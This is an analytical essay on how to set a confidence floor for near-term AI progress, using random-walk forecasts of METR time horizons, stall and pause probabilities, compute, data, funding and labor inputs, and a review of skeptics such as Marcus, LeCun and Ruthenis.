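Other technologies are the obvious comparison. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 of them, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. They assumed that the logarithm of each cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. Each year's change starts from where the last one ended, so a bad year isn't made up later.

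To forecast k years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the past m years and multiply it by k. If the shocks have standard deviation s, the variance of the forecast error is:

s² (k + k²/m)

The shocks of k future years add up to a variance of s²k. The average change is estimated from only m past years, so the estimate has a variance of s²/m. Over k years the error in that estimate is multiplied by k, which adds s²k²/m to the variance of the forecast.

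Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from each possible past date, using only the previous five yearly changes. Their data allowed 8,212 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts. Some of the technologies had clear breaks in their trends, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

Suppose the time horizon grows by an average of 1.7 doublings a year, which is METR's original seven-month doubling time. Suppose also that this average is estimated from six yearly changes, and that yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. The variance of a one-year forecast is then 0.49 × (1 + 1/6) = 0.57, so its standard deviation is 0.76 doublings. The 5th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations below the average, at 1.7 − 1.24 = 0.46 doublings. The 95% floor after one year is therefore about 1.4 times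 today's value, compared with a median forecast of 3.2 times. After two years, the same method gives a floor of about 2.9 times and a median of 10.6 times.

These floors are too high, for two reasons. The size of the shocks is estimated from only six yearly changes, which calls for a distribution with fatter tails, Student's t. The shocks also tend to persist, so a bad year makes another more likely. Across the 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts.

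| Version of the forecast | 95% floor after one year | 95% floor after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 1.4 times today's value | 2.9 times |
| With Student's t | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| With Student's t and doubled squared errors | 0.7 times | 1.1 times |

The best existing model won't get worse, so in practice the 0.7 means today's level. With both corrections, the lower bound for the first year at 95% confidence is zero growth, even under a method that forecasts rapid growth.

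The result for solar panels was similar. Their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, yet Farmer and Lafond forecast a probability of about 5% that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The lower bound on progress over those 17 years, at 95% confidence, was therefore about zero.

The AI example assumes yearly shocks of 0.7 doublings, which is probably too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell fastest, halved about 1.2 times a year on average, with yearly shocks almost as large. Their two fits of this relationship imply shocks of about 0.8 or 1.3 doublings for something growing by 1.7 doublings a year.

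Today's value is uncertain too. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a floor of 1.4 times today's value could fail because of measurement error alone.

The sample also leaves out some of the most relevant cases. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because the costs of those 13 had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop, so the test probably understates the chance of a stall.

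Basing the forecast on a variable other than time may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on a product's total world production to date. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### The probability of a stall decides the floor

The simple random walk gives only about a 1 in 700 chance of no growth over two years, because that would take a run of very bad shocks. Gott's rule gives a 12.5% or 22% chance that progress stalls at some point in those two years. The random walk describes how a growing technology varies from year to year, and it does not separately allow for the possibility that whatever drives the growth stops.

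A forecaster can add a possible break to the simple random walk. Let p be the probability that progress stalls immediately, so that the best model in two years is no better than today's. With probability 1 − p, the random walk applies. If p is above 5%, the chance of no growth is also above 5%, so the 95% floor is today's level. If p is smaller, the floor is below the random walk's 5th percentile.

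| Chance of an immediate stall | 95% floor after two years | 90% floor after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 times today's value | 3.8 times |
| 2% | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 4% | 1.7 times | 3.1 times |
| 6% | today's level | 2.7 times |
| 8% | today's level | 2.1 times |
| 12% | today's level | today's level |

Raising p from 4% to 6% removes the 95% floor on further gains. Once p is above 5%, the expected growth rate no longer affects this floor, so it is the same for a forecaster who expects the horizon to grow 17-fold a year as for one who expects it to double. A forecaster who accepts 90% confidence can still set a substantial floor when p is 6% or 8%.

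A later stall does less damage because models keep their earlier gains. Gott's rule spreads the risk of a stall over time, so it still implies at least 4.4 months of progress at 95% confidence, even though the total risk of a stall over two years is well above 5%.

Much of the disagreement about a floor is therefore about whether the chance of a stall is nearer 2% or 10%. Past progress is only weak evidence on this question. Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of a stall is 3% a year and another thinks it is 8%. There has been no stall in the 14 years since 2012. The probability of that is 65% if the first forecaster is right and 31% if the second is. This record favors the lower figure by only about two to one, so a firmer answer requires evidence about what causes progress and what could stop it.

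## Which inputs will keep progress going, and what could cut them off?

Whether AI progress stalls depends partly on what drives it, which statistical rules and trend lines leave out. When Ho and colleagues extended the rise in capability scores to October 2028, they got a time horizon of 17 weeks, but warned that the method doesn't account for what drives the trend. Some drivers are already in place, such as models that companies have trained but not released. Researchers have to keep developing others, such as new training methods.

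### Stronger models that companies haven't released

By December 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November. They scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on its internal version of the ECI, according to 机器之心. Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale, scored 179.4. The November model is 6.9 points ahead of it, and Anthropic already uses it internally.

The best public ECI score in Epoch AI's records rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026. At that pace, 6.9 points is nearly six months of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, and at that pace 6.9 points is only two months. The conversion is rough because Anthropic's index relies mostly on the company's private tests and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The slower pace is more relevant to a lower bound because it shows how much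 of a slow year's gain already exists.

OpenAI has a stronger unreleased model as well, but it has published only that model's pretraining loss.

These models guarantee progress for the public only if the companies release them or something built from them. Release is less certain than it used to be. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has paused model launches as a safety measure. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. If that run takes three or four months and reinforcement learning takes a few more, the model won't be ready until about the middle of 2027. Until then, Anthropic's gains would have to come from models it has already pretrained.

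### Better training methods

In December 2026 Kaplan credited better methods with most of the recent growth in capability, since most of that year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply there notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to limit its pace.

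Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it wants regulators to rely less on the size of training runs. But the disclosure also has disadvantages for Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it helps competitors and that the lower legal threshold Anthropic favors, 10^25 operations, would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The claim is therefore fairly credible for Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, since McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

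Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold a year inside companies.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured much slower progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10^19 operations, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from new data without the new recipe.

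Together they give a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is far below sixfold, probably in part because Patel and Han's models were so small. A run of 10^26 operations is ten million times as large as theirs. Patel and Han think newer recipes helped mainly by making huge runs possible, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small experiment can't show this. Better data may also matter less to large models, which have more capacity to learn from text of uneven quality. The split between data and recipes could therefore be quite different at the frontier.

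Even a rate of 1.9-fold a year helps set a lower bound, because it came from published work, without the leading companies' private methods and mostly without help from AI. On a log scale, this is about a third of the sixfold rate, so a year at this pace would bring the progress that normally takes about four months.

### Chips and electricity

If new chips became scarce, companies could still train models on the chips they already have. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 100,000 of them would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, using roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and networking.

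In late 2025, Epoch AI expected several American data centers to reach a gigawatt during 2026. One gigawatt can power about 700,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10^27 operations in about six weeks. A company with such a site could train a model with more than ten times the compute of most of this year's Claude models without buying another chip. This is a reserve in case algorithmic progress slows. At the usual growth rate of fourfold a year, compute takes about 20 months to increase tenfold. Using the reserve would leave fewer chips for customers and researchers.

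More capacity is coming in 2027. Epoch AI also found that builders can finish a gigawatt site in two years or less, so most of the large sites due to open in 2027 must already be under construction. A late grid connection or a chip shortage could delay some of them but would be unlikely to stop all of them.

The limits for the rest of the decade are further away. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, while chip production would have allowed about 9 × 10^29 operations and data about 2 × 10^30. The estimate is more than two years old and assumes that someone is willing to pay. Even if it is 100 times too high, runs of 20 times 10^26 operations would be feasible.

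### If compute stopped growing

Researchers need compute for experiments as well as final training runs, so a shortage could also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modeled this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They assumed that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, which makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly later in the decade, they found that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies.

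The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the time horizon has been growing sevenfold a year, driven by fourfold growth in training compute and sixfold algorithmic progress. If compute then stopped growing, the outcome would depend on what happened to the methods:

| Algorithmic progress after compute stops growing | Growth of the time horizon in one year |
|---|---|
| Continues at sixfold a year | 3.0 times |
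| Slows to 2.4-fold a year | 1.7 times |
| Stops too | None |

The last row follows from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's assumption. The Claude models improved quickly without very large training runs, which is evidence against the strictest version of that assumption. It doesn't refute it, because Anthropic's total compute may have grown a lot. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because it is used for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

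### Training data

Training text may run short well before electricity does. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

Developers make this worse by training models on more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 per parameter. Training costs more this way, but the resulting model is smaller and cheaper to run. Patel and Han write that frontier models go up to 100 times beyond the ratio. At 100 times the ratio, a model that uses 150 billion parameters for each token would need all 300 trillion tokens. Its training run would take about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, not far above the size of today's runs.

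A developer that ran short of training data could go back toward the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. A run of 10^27 operations would then need only about 58 trillion tokens, for a model with nearly three trillion parameters. A model that large would cost more to run, so a data shortage would raise running costs before it stopped progress.

The bigger risk is to gains from better data. Patel and Han warn that if synthetic data (text that models write for training) helps only a little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, because filtering can improve a fixed set of text only so far. They say they have no particular reason to expect this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses both fell in 2026, so neither company seems to have reached the limit yet.

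### Money

Money could disappear faster than any other input. AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic's dipped below their $83 offering price within days of its stock market debut in November. Anthropic's shares had recovered to $98.85 by November 30, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They rose about 8% that morning, on the day Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

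A lower share price makes it harder for a company to raise new money, but the company keeps what it has already raised. It therefore affects data centers planned for 2028 more than those opening in 2027. A crash now would probably take a year or so to reduce the compute available for training, unless lenders abandoned half-finished sites.

A deep funding crisis would end the growth in compute, but companies would probably keep training models. At $2 an hour for each chip, running 100,000 H100s for 29 days costs about $140 million. Even if experiments and salaries made the total several times larger, a company with substantial revenue could afford a few such runs a year after outside investors had left.

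### Research labor

Progress also depends on human labor. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety-related work such as alignment. This deliberately reduces the labor spent on capabilities, though AI may be replacing some of that labor.

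Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's individual researchers. His estimate is much lower than eightfold because writing code is only part of research.

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. METR also found that the speed of Anthropic's development had roughly doubled within a year. But nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speed-up might have come from reinforcement learning instead, as OpenAI's did in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it.

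### When AI research could feed on itself

If AI does more of the research, better AI could speed up further AI progress. But improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which slows progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a model of whether the feedback from better AI could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

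In many such models, the answer depends on a ratio that Davidson calls r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. For example, when r is 1.5, twice as many researchers have 1.6 times as much work to do, so the next doubling takes about 20% less time. If r is below 1, progress slows. When r is 0.7, they have 2.7 times as much work, and the next doubling takes about 35% longer.

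When r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. If the first doubling took five months, the third would take about nine. So someone can reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, without expecting progress to stall.

Compute could hold the process back even if r is high. AI researchers can suggest any number of ideas, but they need chips to test them. One simple way to represent this is:

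research speed = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

C is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of research labor, both set to 1 today. Doubling the labor makes research 1.33 times as fast, ten times the labor makes it 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labor would only double its speed. A different formula, the square root of C × L, lets labor substitute for compute more easily. Ten times the labor then makes research 3.2 times as fast, and progress with a fixed number of chips accelerates if r is above 2. Nobody yet has the data to tell which formula is more accurate, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has begun to report how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates compute.

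Davidson also considers the complication that some methods bring substantial gains only in large training runs. In an invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Past estimates of r may include gains that appeared only because training runs kept growing, and those gains would be smaller if compute were fixed.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In another invented example, with a longer gap of a year, a company goes from 10^25 operations in 2025 to 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 operations, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, however, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient. The corrected growth rate, measured in logarithms,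 is about a quarter lower. That matters little if r is 3, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9, below the threshold for acceleration.

The possibility of an explosion matters very little for a floor, because a floor describes the unlucky cases. In most of those, AI turns out to be a poor researcher or has no compute for its experiments. Feedback mainly raises the upper end of the forecast.

AI's current help with research raises the lower bound somewhat, because researchers will keep today's coding agents even if the agents never improve. Suppose research effort has to double every year to keep progress steady. If AI has doubled research labor, and effort rises in proportion, progress stays steady for an extra year. If compute limits research as in the first formula, effort rises only 1.33-fold, which is enough for about five months.

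### Deliberate slowing

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of two of the strongest AI companies proposed limits on their companies' progress. Forecasters now have more reason to consider a pause than they did a year ago.

In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, then adds coordination among democracies, and finally with countries such as China. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but writes that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In November OpenAI's Pachocki proposed common limits based on pretraining loss. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan would combine loss with measures of finished models and of how much AI speeds up research.

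*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Parekh reports that the company wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

These steps would slow progress by weeks or months. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, a six-week delay leaves it about 20% lower on any given date than it would be without the delay. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months if each wait held up the next model completely.

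Critics want much more. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown lasting many years. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the total compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. This would be harder to get around than a cap on single training runs because it would also cover the experiments that produce better methods.

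The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is milder. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that companies agreed under it to establish standards and best practices for safety, and Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither account describes a limit on the pace of development. Governments may go further, and Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions. A lawsuit against the developers could also force a pause if a court ordered them to stop training.

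A pause in the United States alone might not hold back the world's best models for long. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Chinese developers kept up their pace without new American models to learn from, they would pass today's American models in about that time. Only an international pause could halt progress at the global frontier for years.

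### A floor with and without a pause

Suppose a forecaster sees a 3% chance that progress stalls immediately for technical or financial reasons, and a separate 4% chance that governments impose a lasting international pause. Both figures are invented. With the same simple random walk as before for all other cases, the floors on the time horizon after two years are:

| Type of floor | 95% confidence | 90% confidence |
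|---|---|---|
| Barring a pause | 2.1 times today's value | 3.3 times |
| Unconditional | Today's level | 2.5 times |

A small chance of a pause removes the 95% lower bound on further gains and reduces the 90% lower bound by about a quarter, even though the technology is as promising as before. Voluntary delays of a few weeks have much less effect because progress resumes afterwards.

An investor loses money whatever causes a stall, and so needs the unconditional floor. A regulator deciding whether to impose a pause needs the conditional floor, because it describes what to expect if nobody intervenes.

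### How much progress each input secures

The figures below are rough, and each assumes the other inputs remain available. They can't be added, because the same months of progress would use several inputs at once. An international pause could interrupt every input listed, although the unreleased models would still exist.

| Input | Progress it secures | What else would interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
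| Unreleased models | 2 to 6 months | Decisions not to release them, for a floor on public models |
| Existing chips and power | About 20 months of normal growth in training compute | Customers and experiments needing the same chips |
| Data centers due in 2027 | About 12 months of further growth in compute | Grid delays, a war that cuts chip supply, or lenders abandoning unfinished sites |
| Training data | Enough text for a run of 10^27 operations, or about 20 months of growth in compute | High running costs, or synthetic data that adds little |
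| Algorithmic progress | About 4 months' worth in each year, at the slowest measured rate | A shortage of compute for experiments, or a lack of new ideas |
| Money already raised | About 12 months | A credit crisis severe enough to stop current spending |
| AI's existing help with research | 5 to 12 months | Faster-rising difficulty, or limits on using AI for capabilities research |

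## Why do some researchers expect progress to stall?

AI progress could stall even with plentiful chips, data and money if current methods stopped turning them into better models. Several researchers have argued for years that large language models will reach such a limit, however much companies spend. But few of the best-known skeptics predict an actual stall, and the AI results of 2026 challenge most of their arguments.

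### Stopping, slowing and falling short

A skeptic may think that progress will stop, slow, or continue without reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do). People often conflate these claims in public debate, but they have very different consequences for a lower bound on near-term progress.

A time horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 129 days would reach about 280 hours after a year. If each doubling took twice as long, it would still reach about 107 hours, so a slowdown would reduce the lower bound on further gains but not eliminate it. The horizon would stay at 40 hours only if progress stopped. The claim that AI will fall short of AGI has little effect on the lower bound, because a model could handle 280-hour software tasks and still be unable to manage a hospital ward.

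Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to keep improving but thinks full automation is a long way off. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a Dwarkesh Patel podcast, he gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, because the evidence that AI could speed up research that much on a fixed stock of chips seems too weak to him. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50%. Yet Erdil still expects large gains during 2027, when he thinks AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

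A 2025 podcast episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, gives some of the reasons for expecting AGI to take so long. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. Very smart AI would likewise be one part of a larger change. This argument is about how long the economy takes to transform, so someone can accept it and still expect models to keep improving.

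Predictions that give a date for a plateau are much rarer. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written in 2025, predicts that by the end of 2027 people will broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing and will be discussing what should replace them. Lunt still expects some progress, with AI staying on task much longer without supervision and beating a wide variety of games it has not played before.

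### Can a text predictor reason reliably?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for longer than almost anyone that scaling up text prediction won't produce reliable reasoning. In his view, a network trained to predict text picks up statistical patterns in its examples, so it does well on problems that resemble those examples but fails unpredictably on others. He thinks reliable AI will have to combine networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules as ordinary software does.

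In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". It gave no date by which progress would stop and no measure for checking the claim. The essay was wrong about the next few years, because the best models have improved enormously since then.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put a related argument in mathematical form in 2023. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover. The probability that an answer of n tokens is right is then:

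P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate e is 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is right less than once in 20,000 tries. The formula is correct, but it wrongly assumes that errors are final. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. If a model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the success rate for 10,000 tokens rises to about 90%.

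The most demanding test so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized version of it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language whose software rejects a proof if any step fails. Alpöge and the models must therefore have repaired every error along the way. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library have since verified the result, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

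The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also answers the objection that AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Nobody could rule that out by looking at the earlier successes. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, has since reported two proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of computation.

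Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks people have misread it. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The proof also relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people wrote. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

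Most of this is fair, and Marcus did predict in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. The chess comparison is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the same family of Claude models writes a large share of Anthropic's software. Mathlib doesn't explain everything either, since the finished proof is about eight times as long as the library.

The 2026 results therefore refute the claim that language models can't sustain a long chain of correct reasoning, at least when software catches their mistakes. They don't show that a model is reliable without that software, and they leave open whether it reasons in any deeper sense, a question that Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as far from settled. That question affects a lower bound on progress only indirectly, because a model that reaches right answers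 for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail when the problems change, which makes its past scores a poorer guide to new kinds of task.

Marcus now focuses more on money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published a week before the Riemann proof, Marcus complains about high costs, elusive profits and poor reliability, but no longer predicts that capability will stop rising. Marcus allows that models may be getting more reliable, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

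### Is something missing from the current methods?

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, published *A Bear Case*, one of the most detailed skeptical forecasts of the period. Ruthenis expected AI to keep progressing, but in ways that had less and less to do with models "getting generally smarter". Ruthenis thought that none of the known ways of improving AI would be enough for AGI, which would require a further insight, probably in the 2030s.

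Ruthenis thinks AI models lack the ability to stay on track through a long series of unfamiliar, interdependent steps, which building a new company or theory constantly requires. Ruthenis had expected reasoning models to learn a compact, general procedure that would let them think productively for as long as they needed. Instead, in Ruthenis's view, each model learned to reason only up to a certain length, and extending that length took another round of scaling. Each round of training would therefore let agents manage only slightly longer tasks, while requiring steeply more compute.

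That has not happened on METR's tasks, where the best time horizon grew roughly 25-fold between April 2025 and November 2026. Progress doesn't seem to have required much compute at Anthropic, where most of the year's models needed only modest training runs.

Ruthenis had already objected in the post that METR's tasks are much cleaner than real work. But there is some evidence that agents can handle messier work too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, which it needed because it had forgotten where it stored some credentials. This is much easier than founding a company, but the agent did complete a project with several unrelated stages.

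The bear case also made an exception for the possibility that AI would solve mathematics. AI has not solved all of it, but in 2026 it has come close enough that the exception arguably applies. Ruthenis's main prediction, that AGI needs a new insight, does not come due before the 2030s, and nothing has refuted it.

LeCun argues that models trained on text lack a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave that would let them predict what their actions will do. In early 2022 he predicted that no language model would ever learn that pushing a table also moves the object on top of it, because nobody writes this down. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. His failed prediction shows how risky it is to infer from a theory of learning what a model will never do. LeCun's broader claim is that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, which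 is different from claiming that they will stop improving. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems based on world models.

Lunt also expects a plateau for architectural reasons. Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. Lunt argues that language models have improved at shallow thinking but hardly at all at deep thinking, because the models are very wide and not very deep. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can do at most 96 steps in sequence before it has to output a token. Lunt adds that the model then loses all its intermediate work and starts again with only the text it has written.

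A language model can perform only a limited number of steps per token, but one that writes out 10,000 tokens of reasoning passes through its layers 10,000 times. It also stores internal results for each token and can use them when processing every later token. However, it can't feed a result from its top layers back into the bottom ones except through the text, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

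Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. That prediction has already failed. Besides the Riemann proof, an OpenAI model solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours, as Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The deadline for most of the other predictions is still a year away. Lunt described the predictions as guesses based on experience of using the models for programming, and the mathematics of 2026 is a strong reason to doubt the theory behind them.

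### Were reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cheap, one-time gains?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in late 2025 that reasoning models improved quickly because developers had barely used RL before, so they could multiply the compute for it many times without adding much to the total bill. Once RL takes up a large share of training, he argued, multiplying its compute again greatly increases the total cost.

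If RL uses a share s of training compute and a developer multiplies RL compute by k, total training compute grows by a factor of 1 − s + s·k.

| RL's share of training compute | Total cost after 10 times as much RL | Total cost after 100 times as much RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 times | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 11 times |
| 50% | 5.5 times | 51 times |

RL's lower returns make this worse. In OpenAI's early charts, RL needed far more extra compute than longer reasoning did for the same gain. Ord calculated that scaling up RL by the same factor again would take a million data centers and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

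Vladimir Nesov, who analyzes AI compute on LessWrong, also thinks the present pace depends on growth in spending that can't last. Nesov predicted in 2025 that, without an intelligence explosion, sometime between 2028 and 2034, and probably around 2030, companies would no longer be able to scale up by spending more. Growth in compute would then slow to the rate at which chips improve.

Ord's argument gives no date for a slowdown in overall progress, but one can be derived from the OECD working paper's figures, which have RL compute catching up with the total available sometime in 2026. If cheap RL had been the only driver of progress, gains should have started to shrink this year. Instead, scores at Anthropic rose faster. Pretraining improved again, and better methods got more from the same compute. Ord may well be right about the cost of the next RL scale-up, but other gains arrived before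 it became a problem.

Longer reasoning also makes a model more expensive to run. A developer pays for training once, but users pay for inference compute every time they run the model. If progress had come mostly from longer reasoning, the best results would soon be too expensive to use.

One online commenter suggested checking whether the inference cost of METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If both double every 129 days, a task that would take a person twice as long costs twice as much, and the price per hour of human work replaced stays the same. If costs doubled every 60 days instead, that price would rise nearly tenfold a year, and AI would soon cost more than the people it was replacing. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has analyzed inference costs on these tasks and concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable inference scaling.

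This is a good reply to the worry about inference, but it doesn't cover the cost of RL training. Spending on inference has also grown quickly inside the companies. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents per person per day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some were using up to $23,000 a day by November. These totals also rise when a researcher runs more agents at once, so they don't show that any single task got more expensive. But the chips that run the agents can't train new models at the same time, which could slow progress in a way that a comparison of doubling times would miss.

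### Models that don't learn on the job

People improve at a job by doing it, while a language model's parameters stay the same after training, however often someone corrects it. In 2025, Patel considered this the main reason AGI was not close. Patel compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Models also need far more practice than people. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II to reach the top league.

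Patel never predicted a stall. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and in early 2026 would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

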